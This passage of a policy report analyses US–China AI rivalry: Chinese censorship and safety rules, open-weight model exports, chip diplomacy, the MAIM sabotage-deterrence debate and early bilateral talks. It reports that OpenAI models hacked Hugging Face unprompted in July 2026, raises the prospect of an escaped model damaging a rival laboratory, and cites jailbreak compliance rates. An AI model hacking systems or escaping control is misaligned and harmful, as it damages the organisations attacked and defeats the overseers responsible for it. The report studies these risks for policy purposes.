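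CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write bad code for particular groups. It suggested that training the model to respond negatively to certain subjects had affected its unrelated work, as other researchers have seen when they train models on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. This is the better explanation, because a saboteur would be unlikely to settle for eight extra flawed programs in every hundred, or to target Tibetans rather than the Pentagon. A bank that uses the code has the same problem whatever the cause, and should check all of R1's code because the baseline rate of flawed programs was already 19%.

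#### State media in Western models

Beijing may also influence models that it doesn't regulate. In *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (2025), Waight, Yang and colleagues found that about 1.6% of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public collection of web pages that developers use for training, overlapped with text from Chinese state media. When they trained an open American model further on such text, its answers about China's government became more favourable. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English.

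The extra training is good evidence that state media can shift a model. The comparison of languages is weaker evidence, because Chinese and English text differ in many other ways and outsiders can't inspect what commercial developers trained on. Any developer that collects Chinese text will collect a lot of propaganda, because state media publish a great deal, their work is free and appears on many sites, and censors remove much of what would contradict it. This can happen without a plan to influence American AI, but now that the effect is publicly known, a government could start to exploit it deliberately.

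### Chinese safety rules

Much of China's AI regulation deals with political content, but Chinese officials also worry about dangers that concern American laboratories. TC260 first published the AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024, and a second version followed in September 2025 that covers loss of human control over AI, help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the spread of flaws through open-weight models. The framework is guidance, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. The registration tests are binding, but they set no pass mark for a model's ability to help with weapons or hacking.

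In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments to test their models for dangers and to keep staff who work on safety. Z.ai had joined American companies in signing the Seoul AI summit commitments that May. But CAISI found that the most secure model DeepSeek released afterwards complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. On this evidence, DeepSeek had put much more work into political restrictions, which the law requires, than into preventing misuse.

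Moonshot went further in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing material on cyberattacks from the model's training. According to The Next Web, this cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal eliminated about a sixth of the improvement. General programming skill probably accounts for most of the rest, and a laboratory can't remove that without ruining the product.

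For an open-weight model, removing dangerous material from the training data is still a better safeguard than teaching the model to refuse, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested the method on biological weapons. Fairly small models trained without the dangerous text resisted relearning it through up to 300 million tokens of further training. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, though, and an agent hacking a network can look up much of what it needs. Moonshot lowered the score despite a commercial reason to keep it high, which makes this one of the more convincing voluntary safety measures by a Chinese laboratory.

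## Competition for the rest of the world: open models and AI exports

Most countries cannot build a frontier model, so they have to choose whose AI to use and on what terms. Chinese laboratories let them download strong models for free, and Beijing also offers them a seat in a new international organisation. Washington offers countries it trusts better chips and models, sold together as an American system. China's offer has spread quickly, but it gives Beijing less power over users than the American offer gives Washington.

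### Free models and a seat in Shanghai

Many Chinese models have licences that let anyone use, change and sell them without paying a fee. Beijing presents this openness as part of its foreign policy. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. It calls for open-source cooperation, help for developing countries and a central role for the United Nations. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

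Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The signatories include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela and Ethiopia (China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026), but no major Western democracy. WAICO is outside the UN system, though Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

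WAICO's members have received little concrete benefit so far. Xinhua's summaries of the agreement describe principles and aims but mention no chips, models or money. President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places over five years, which is 1,000 a year for the whole developing world. WAICO is less than five months old, so the lack of concrete benefits is weak evidence of failure. For now, its main attraction is that it gives a vote on AI to governments that have no frontier laboratory and no place in US-led groupings.

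### The American system

President Trump set up the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Under the program, companies form consortia to sell chips, cloud computing, models, security and applications together. The government can support them with loans, guarantees and diplomacy.

By July 2026 the Commerce Department had received 78 applications to its AI export programme, three times what it expected, and officials were worried about having too few staff (IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). In November it chose a first group of 33 and said companies could apply for help with specific foreign deals from the 30th, according to 财联社's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). The programme has therefore had no time to produce sales. Federal help remains conditional even for those selected (EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name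 Nvidia*, 2026).

*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) mentions priority in export reviews as one benefit. That priority became more valuable the same week, when the November chip rule required licences for five more countries. The department that handles these licences can now also offer some customers a faster review.

*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. The number of applications doesn't show whether this is happening, since any exporter would like free government backing. A better test would be how many sales American companies make through the programme in countries they would otherwise have ignored or lost to Huawei.

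#### The Gulf agreements

Washington has made its largest offers to the Gulf states, which have money and energy but no chips. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary plan to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for the local company G42 and the rest for American companies building there.

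The approvals came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department cleared up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. G42's allotment was about a third of its reported share for one year. Over the next six months the department cleared 150,000 chips, probably older ones, for Tencent alone.

Still, the Gulf offers the best evidence that scarce chips can change a country's alignment. Under American pressure, G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies and began removing Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. No government has had to make similar concessions to use Qwen.

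#### Pax Silica

In December 2025, the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that want to secure the minerals, chips and energy that AI needs. Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands joined at a summit in June 2026, where Washington committed $50 million in aid and announced the "Pax Pass", a platform to help AI goods move between partners, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026).

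The size of the grouping depends on which document's supporters one counts. IANS counted over 20 supporting countries, while Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026) counted 35 behind the wider effort. In November, only ten countries, including India and the United States, signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting technology (Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports. Membership doesn't protect a country from American controls. The November chip rule covers Singapore, which was one of the first countries to sign up to Pax Silica.

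### How widely the world uses Chinese models

Several organisations have tried to measure the use of Chinese models. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, count downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for open models. OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests to many different models, publishes how many tokens each one handles. Menlo Ventures, an American investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, commissioned a survey of about 400 executives who control AI budgets at American companies, which 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026) reports together with the OpenRouter data. Their results differ enormously:

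| What is counted | Chinese share |
|---|---|
| Downloads of leading open models, to March 2026 | 56% |
| New models built on an existing open model, February 2026 | 70% |
| Tokens handled by OpenRouter, 2–8 November 2026 | 55% |
| American companies' spending on open models, 2026 | 89% |
| American companies' spending on all models, 2026 | about 4% |

The last figure is 89% of the 4% of model spending that goes to open models. It leaves out closed Chinese models, on which American companies probably spend very little.

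Downloads are the weakest measure of use. A program that downloads a model for every automated test adds to the count each time, while a bank that downloads a model once and serves a million customers with it counts once. Models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and those above 100 billion for 1%, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). China's lead in downloads therefore has little to do with Kimi K3.1 Pro or any other model near the frontier.

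Alibaba claimed three billion Qwen downloads in six months and more than 300,000 derivatives, or models that others have built from Qwen (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Hugging Face counted only 151,448 derivatives in August. Even the lower number is 2.6 times Meta's, and derivatives are better evidence of adoption than downloads because somebody has to choose a model and work on it. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that researchers also favor Qwen, which appeared in 22% of papers that used a single family of models, compared with 1.9% for Google's Gemma and 0.7% for OpenAI's open models.

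OpenRouter measures actual work, but its customers are mostly developers who shop around on price. A company that buys directly from OpenAI doesn't appear in its figures. Agents send 79% of the tokens and may reread the same text dozens of times in one task, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). One cheap model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, handled almost half of the Chinese total in early November.

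American companies earn far more from AI than Chinese companies do. Open models cost an average of 13 cents per million tokens and closed ones 70 cents, according to the Menlo figures in 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). At those prices, a company that did a fifth of its work on open models would spend only about 4% of its model budget on them. Much of the money spent on open models doesn't reach China, because American companies such as Fireworks run the downloaded models for a fee. Among Chinese models, Qwen leads in downloads but gets 3% of American companies' spending on open models, while Kimi gets 61%.

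The savings for a small company can still be large. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with 25 employees, was spending more on Claude than on its payroll. It switched to DeepSeek V4 in June 2026 and says its costs fell by about 95%, while requests succeeded as often as before and answers were slightly slower. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default for its engineers and cut its AI spending by nearly half. Cursor, which sells an AI programming tool, built its own model on a Chinese open one. On OpenRouter, American companies sent 4.5% of their tokens to Chinese models in early 2025 and up to 46% in the first half of 2026, according to 许 in *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%*.

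### What a country loses when its supplier withdraws

Suppose a health ministry uses AI to summarise patients' records. What happens after a quarrel with its supplier depends on what the ministry was getting from it:

| The supplier withdraws | What stops at once | What the ministry keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a closed model | All work that relies on the model | Its own data and instructions |
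| Rented cloud computing | Everything running there, including open models | Copies of data and weights stored elsewhere |
| Sales of chips | Nothing | The chips it has, until they fail or become outdated |
| An open model it has already downloaded | Nothing | The model, but no new versions |

Closed models and cloud services are the most exposed to a cutoff because the supplier can end access within hours, as customers abroad learned when they lost Fable in June. Actions by governments other than the United States can also lead to a cutoff. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended email and other services for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored the services after Nayara went to court.

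Losing access to new chips hurts more slowly. If the ministry owned 1,600 H200s and 5% failed each year, it would still have about 1,240 after five years. That is enough to run many copies of a compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which fits on 16 chips. But the ministry would struggle to expand the service, and spare parts might be hard to get.

A supplier cannot take back an open model. If Moonshot deleted K3.1 Pro, the ministry's copy would still work as before, but the ministry would have to find and fix its flaws without Moonshot's help. After two years without a replacement, a model that was 52 days behind the frontier at launch would be more than two years behind.

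A country that uses an open model is mostly independent of the model's developer but still depends on whoever makes the chips. For most countries that means Nvidia, because Huawei can't make enough chips even for China's own needs. A government that wants independence from both powers could sensibly buy American chips now and run Chinese models on them.

### How Hugging Face investigated its own break-in

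Hugging Face had to rely on a downloaded model in July 2026, after OpenAI's models hacked it. The company wanted to use AI to work out what the attackers had done from records of more than 17,000 of their actions. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first sent the records to leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker.

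Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days, and the stolen passwords and attack code in the records never left the company. Hugging Face advises others to test a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an attack.

*Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, used the case to promote "China's vision of open, shared AI development". The case is a better argument for open weights than for China. Hugging Face needed a good model that nobody else could block, and an American open model of the same quality would have served as well. Z.ai gained good publicity, but it could neither see Hugging Face's work nor stop it.

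The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has since argued that China is winning the AI race. Stan (2026) observes in *Hugging Face CEO* that this view is convenient for a business built on hosting open models. But Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The lack of restrictions that helped its investigators would also help a criminal, so the better remedy is for American companies to give verified defenders quick access to less restricted models.

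### Do open weights give Beijing influence?

Beijing could order a Chinese company to close its servers, cutting off customers who use its models there, but it could not switch off models that users have downloaded. Rai reports that Alibaba offers Qwen through its own cloud to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa. Those customers depend on a Chinese company much as Fable's users depend on an American one.

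Beijing might also hope to influence what people read. Users can train the political slant out of a downloaded model, but few will. In the Menlo survey, only 10% of AI developers did any further training of models, and 91% of those relied on outside partners. Most users therefore get whatever slant the laboratory left in the weights. Political slant matters much more when a school system uses Qwen to teach history than when a company uses Kimi to write software.

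Habit is another possible source of influence, because developers build tools around the models they know. So far, though, developers have switched easily. Meta's Llama had 37.4% of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025, but by August it was no longer among the ten models that Lambert and Brand could track. If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing good models, their users could leave just as quickly if someone else offered an equally good free model. Such an alternative is doubtful at present, because The AI Wire reports that most American open models above 100 billion parameters are themselves built on Chinese ones.

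Washington also has some power over how Chinese models spread. Their main distributor, Hugging Face, is an American company. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Nvidia has bought it. American officials could press Hugging Face to remove Chinese models. That would inconvenience new users, but existing copies would keep working and other websites would offer the files.

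Open weights seem to help Beijing mostly by weakening American leverage. A threat to cut off access to Claude is less frightening to a country that has a decent substitute on its own servers. China also gains goodwill and a large community of foreign developers who improve its models for free. These benefits matter, but they give China much less influence than the power to demand that a country remove a rival's equipment.

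### Will the best Chinese models stay open?

Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen4-Max, its flagship of November 2026. If other Chinese laboratories also withheld the weights of their best models, foreign customers would have to use those models through Chinese servers, and Beijing would gain leverage that it lacks when the weights are open.

Laboratories have a strong financial incentive to withhold their weights, because a laboratory that publishes them pays for the training and then competes with every company that runs the model without having paid for it. Moonshot partly solved this problem by selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing the weights, and it could easily lengthen that period.

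Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed is only weak evidence that Chinese developers are moving away from open models, because the company also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed in 2025. It has long given away smaller models to attract developers and charged for its largest. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have more reason to keep releasing open models, because they need to get foreign users' attention and have fewer chips to serve those users themselves. Stronger evidence would be one of these three keeping a flagship model closed for months.

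Governments that plan around Chinese models should still assume that the free releases could end. They would keep the models they had already downloaded, but a health service or an army that expected a free upgrade every six months would have to start paying or find another supplier.

### What other countries want

Few governments want to join either side. Kazakhstan announced a deal for up to $2 billion of Nvidia's chips, and eight months later its president praised China's leadership in founding WAICO. Indonesia and Brazil also joined WAICO, and four months later the United States required licences for advanced chips going to both countries. The rule cites the risk of diversion, not WAICO, but Indonesian officials could reasonably conclude that they were right to keep a second supplier.

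Richer countries are trying to build their own models. In 2025, South Korea chose five organisations, including LG and the internet company Naver, to develop competitive Korean models, and three Korean models were among the most popular new releases on Hugging Face in February 2026. According to Hugging Face (2026), open models appeal to governments because a government can train one on local data, under its own laws and on its own hardware. Instead of starting from nothing, a country can adapt Qwen for a small fraction of what a new model would cost, though the adapted model inherits Qwen's weaknesses.

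Poorer countries worry more about being shut out. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, has warned against denying countries technology in the name of safety. It has a stake in this argument because it is a close partner of China and has spent decades under nuclear export controls. Still, the worry is reasonable, since the order against Fable cut off Pakistan along with everyone else.

But some refusals protect people, including Pakistanis. A model that can break into a power station is dangerous in any criminal's hands, and countries with weak computer security have the most to lose. Suppliers could meet much of Pakistan's objection by publishing the reasons for a restriction and blocking only the dangerous ability, so that a hospital could still use the rest of the model. They could also give poorer countries early help fixing their software, as the American framework does for selected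 banks and utilities. Countries that get nothing in return for restraint will prefer whichever supplier imposes the fewest conditions, which is now usually a Chinese laboratory.

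## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A state that can't keep powerful AI out of a rival's hands by withholding chips could threaten to wreck the rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers will make such threats anyway and should organise them into a system of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which sold training data to AI companies. They call the system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction" (MAD), in which neither side launched its nuclear weapons because the other could still have destroyed it in return.

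### The proposal

The argument depends on four premises. A state must find it intolerable for a rival to have sole control of superintelligence, because the rival could then dominate that state or lose control of the AI. The state must be able to detect the rival's project before it succeeds. It must also be able to damage the project without unacceptable consequences for itself, and the rival must believe that the state will do so.

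The attacks would escalate in steps. A state would start by spying, move on to covert sabotage that spoils training runs, and then attack data centres openly over networks. If that failed, it could strike the buildings and eventually threaten targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025) explains that escalating gradually gives the rival a chance to back down and shows the attacker whether a milder step was enough. David Abecassis wrote the essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI.

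Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to discuss their red lines, allow inspections and build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They pair deterrence with two other policies. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips, model weights and dangerous abilities away from terrorists and criminals. Competitiveness means staying strong, for example by making AI chips at home in case China seizes Taiwan.

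Nonproliferation and deterrence make conflicting demands on security, because a laboratory has to keep criminals out but remain vulnerable to attack by a foreign state. That corresponds to roughly level 3 on RAND's security scale, about where OpenAI and Anthropic are now. Delaney suggests in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want laboratories to reach level 5.

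### When would a state attack?

Suppose the United States is ahead and China is deciding whether to sabotage its leading project. China gains from attacking if

$$q \times s \times L > C + r \times W$$

Here q is the chance that the project will bring American dominance if China leaves it alone, s is the chance that sabotage stops it, and L is China's loss if the United States dominates. C is the direct cost of the sabotage, r is the risk that it starts a war, and W is the loss from that war.

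With the payoffs from the earlier racing game, L and W are each 6, because mutual restraint scored 6 while domination by a rival and war both scored 0. Suppose sabotage has a 60% chance of working, a 10% chance of starting a war, and a direct cost of 0.3. The left-hand side is then 3.6q and the right-hand side is 0.9, so China should attack once it puts the chance of American dominance above 25%.

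| What the Americans are doing | Beijing's estimate of q | Expected loss avoided | Cost and risk of attack | Beijing's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear threshold: people do the research with AI tools | 10% | 0.36 | 0.9 | Wait |
| Clear threshold: AI does all the research | 50% | 1.80 | 0.9 | Attack |
| Unclear threshold: AI does much of the research, low estimate | 15% | 0.54 | 0.9 | Wait |
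| Unclear threshold: AI does much of the research, high estimate | 45% | 1.62 | 0.9 | Attack |

With a clear threshold, Washington knows what would provoke an attack and can avoid it. The American project is the same in the last two rows, and only Chinese analysts' judgement differs. Washington will continue and be attacked if it assumes that Beijing's estimate is 15% when it is 45%. Beijing can also err, and if it settles on 15% when the true figure is 45%, it will wait while the Americans extend their lead.

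The forum post *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* concludes that MAIM doesn't settle into a Nash equilibrium, a position from which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. This conclusion is too strong, because every game with finitely many players and choices has such an equilibrium, though it may require the players to choose at random. But an equilibrium in which two nuclear powers sometimes risk war would not provide the stability that Hendrycks and colleagues promise.

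The threat also has to change Washington's decision. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected that a country that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, so it may as well try. In the racing game, a country that raced alone scored 9 at a 10% danger of disaster. If sabotage only returned the United States to 6, the score for restraint, the country would have nothing to lose by racing. If the wasted investment left it at 5, sabotage would need a 75% chance of success to deter it. At a 60% chance, racing would still score 6.6 on average. Adding the 10% risk of war would lower that to 5.94, slightly less than restraint, so at those odds sabotage deters racing only when combined with the risk of war.

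*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that MAIM is useful even against a rival that keeps racing. The rival must spend money and effort protecting its project, which slows it down, and its refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions. This is plausible, but it describes hindering a race already under way more than deterring one.

### Would the loser find dominance intolerable?

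Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that a lead in AI would bring domination, because the follower might stay close, steal the leader's model or keep enough nuclear weapons to strike back. In a comment on the article, a defender of MAIM replied that even a short lead could become a large gap in capability if AI sped up research. The commenter also counted stealing a rival's model weights as a kind of maiming attack, since it narrows the gap.

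In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields. He also expects new discoveries to still need years of testing and manufacturing. If he is right, q may never rise sharply enough to justify an attack.

China would also have to recognise the danger. Hendrycks and Khoja think Chinese analysts are as alert to it as American ones. Mazarr disagrees because, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and see no approaching moment of strategic defeat. Gunitsky (2026), in *We’re all going to die?*, notes that China's state security minister wrote in September that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. That shows high-level concern about cyberattacks, but it does not show that China's leaders expect the country to lose its independence.

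### Seeing the project in time

Data centres are easy to find, but it is harder to know what happens inside them. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two mistakes American spies could make. They might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and think it was racing to build superintelligence. Or they might count the chips correctly but miss a new algorithm that makes each one far more useful. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials in two American administrations, even though nobody had been trying to hide it the way they would hide a weapon. Information detailed enough to judge a project's progress is also enough to help the spies' own side copy it.

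Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs develops the next generation without people. They expect this to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. MIRI's essay argues that it could go much faster, and that this is about the latest point at which a line could be drawn. A laboratory could also hand over its research to AIs gradually, so that no single step seemed to justify a war.

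Hendrycks and Khoja answer that red lines need not be exact. Nobody knows exactly which cyberattack would provoke American nuclear retaliation, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. The example only partly supports their argument. Everyone would notice a grid failure, even if they disagreed about how to respond, but outsiders might not notice when a laboratory's last human researcher stopped making decisions.

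Threats of sabotage are also supposed to make rivals accept inspections. MIRI's essay finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't detect, and it needs inspections to detect it. The essay would instead set the limit much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them in one place to train a frontier model, which satellites and customs records could help monitor. But such a limit would also rule out data centres that earn money today, years before anyone could prove a danger, and American data centres have probably exceeded it already. A government could hardly impose this limit on its rivals by threat, though it might agree on one with them.

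### Can sabotage stop a project?

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI projects are fragile. The projects need billions of dollars' worth of equipment, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of chips for months or years. Protecting the equipment, laboratories and chip supply would take time that a developer needs for research.

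Critics point to how much an attacker would have to hit. Mazarr says neither country could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer could rebuild, move its training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. According to MIRI's essay, engineers can restore a spoiled training run from a saved copy, and Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis had seen, the two countries often sabotaged each other's AI, but this never stopped either of them.

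The United States has about 7.2 times as much AI compute as China, according to Epoch AI's figures. An attack that disabled 11% of American chips would cut the ratio to 6.4. To reach parity, China would have to disable 86%. It could achieve more by attacking only the chips that train the most advanced model, if it knew where they were and the Americans couldn't move the work to other chips.

Even so, a delay may be worth more than MIRI's essay suggests. Chinese models are three to eight months behind American ones, so sabotage that delayed the Americans by six months could erase most or all of their lead. But China would have to keep attacking, and the Americans would learn from each attack how to prevent the next.

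Better defences could make the contest more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain as a deterrent.

### Would anyone believe the threat?

The United States could deter China from sabotaging its AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear policy, under which the country might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might reasonably choose to risk American domination later rather than nuclear war now. To justify sabotage, they would also have to treat AI training, which everyone now regards as legitimate, as grounds for an attack.

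Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is self-defence because the real aggression is seeking total dominance. They add that attitudes can change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But a rival whose data centre has been sabotaged may not accept that this was self-defence, especially if the centre was training an ordinary commercial model.

Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the Americans alone have superintelligence, a 60% chance that it will then delay the American project by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen. The figures are personal judgements, but a plan that depends on several uncertain steps is much less likely to succeed than any one of them, and even three steps with an 80% chance each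 would succeed together only 51% of the time.

### How nuclear deterrence differs

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and find none of them securely present in MAIM. The last column gives replies by Hendrycks and Khoja, or ones that follow from their argument:

| Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A launch is an unmistakable trigger | AI advances by degrees | Fully automated research can be the trigger, and vague threats also deter |
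| Radar and satellites show an attack coming | Projects can be hidden or misread | Large data centres are hard to hide |
| The victim knows who attacked | Cyberattacks are hard to trace | Fear of sabotage deters whoever carries it out |
| Weapons survive a first strike | An AI-assisted attack might prevent any response | The saboteur acts first |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage may fail, and developers can rebuild | Delays and defences are costly too |
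| Missiles don't launch themselves | AI may escape control | This gives rivals another reason to intervene |
| Both sides know the rules | Few officials think this way yet | Norms will adapt |

Hendrycks and Khoja consider much of the comparison with nuclear deterrence unfair, because MAIM relies on preemption, not retaliation. Mazarr thinks this reliance on preemption is the problem, because nuclear deterrence was stable when neither side could gain by striking first, while under MAIM both sides must always be ready to strike first. He and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

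A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows what MAIM lacks. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike pays only if victory is worth more than

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the damage from retaliation and I is a fixed cost. Let D be 100 and I be 1. If a first strike has a 90% chance of disarming the enemy, victory only has to be worth about 12. If the chance is 10%, it has to be worth 910. Submarines and hidden missiles keep the peace by keeping π low. A race to superintelligence has no such second strike, and a country that waits is no safer from a disaster caused by its rival's AI. MAIM tries to supply the missing penalty, but sabotage mostly takes away the prize.

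### Resilience and reassurance

Analysts at RAND want to make attacks on AI projects less useful. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win or slow the race. Mazarr would disperse and protect data centres and have both governments promise not to attack each other's AI. Hendrycks and Khoja consider heavily protected projects provocative, because a rival has more reason to panic about a project it can no longer disrupt. Both sides have a point, because dispersal protects a bid for dominance as well as it protects an innocent project.

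Reassurance would reduce L, the loss a rival expects. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that the United States might avert a preventive war merely by making adversaries more confident that it would not trample them. But nobody could enforce such a promise once the United States was dominant. Delaney suggests giving American models a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments, though Beijing would need some way to check that the rule existed and worked.

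### What 2026 changed

Data centres became ordinary targets of war. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes attacks in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine. In October, Ukrainian drones disabled three data centres owned by Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. *Data Centers as Military Objectives*, by the legal scholars Milanovic and Schmitt (2026), examines the justifications Russia and Ukraine gave.

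These attacks support the premise that data centres are easy to damage, and they weaken the objection that striking one is unthinkable. They are much weaker evidence about whether China would strike data centres in Virginia, because Russia and Ukraine were already at war. Hendrycks and Khoja had also compared MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reported that Iran answered military pressure by attacking its neighbours' refineries and oil exports, which makes that example look less reassuring.

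AI projects have also spread across borders. Chinese laboratories train models on rented chips in Southeast Asia, and American companies plan to build data centers in Abu Dhabi. The United States would have to attack Malaysia to destroy a Chinese training cluster in Johor. The November chip rule may push some of the Chinese training back to China, where it would be easier to attribute but riskier to attack.

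The proposed red line has become harder to identify because laboratories increasingly use AI in their own research but have not yet fully automated it. The situation therefore resembles the bottom half of the sabotage table, where analysts looking at the same laboratory could recommend opposite actions.

AI models' hacking ability grew fastest. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) dates "nation-state-level" ability in Anthropic's Mythos to March. According to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), the "critical" hacking ability that worried OpenAI this summer is the most dangerous level in the company's safety framework. With such models, sabotage takes fewer resources and is more likely to work, but defenders can also use them to find flaws in their own systems first. The best of these models are American, while China has more reason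 to attack because it is behind. China's state hackers are formidable without them, but if American defences improve faster than Chinese attacks, Beijing will be left with the more violent options.

OpenAI's models also hacked Hugging Face in July without anyone telling them to. Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence works even if nobody can trace an attack, but a government deciding whether to retaliate needs to know who is responsible. If an escaped American model damaged a Chinese laboratory, the Chinese government would have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether the damage was an accident or the start of a sabotage campaign.

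## The Super Intelligence Dialogue and proposals to slow down together

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for quick messages about AI incidents, the most concrete result of their talks on AI so far. If an escaped American model damaged a Chinese laboratory, for example, a believable message from Washington might stop Beijing from treating the damage as an attack. Some American developers want to go much further and have asked for a coordinated limit on how fast AI advances, which neither government has accepted.

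### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judges the results modest.

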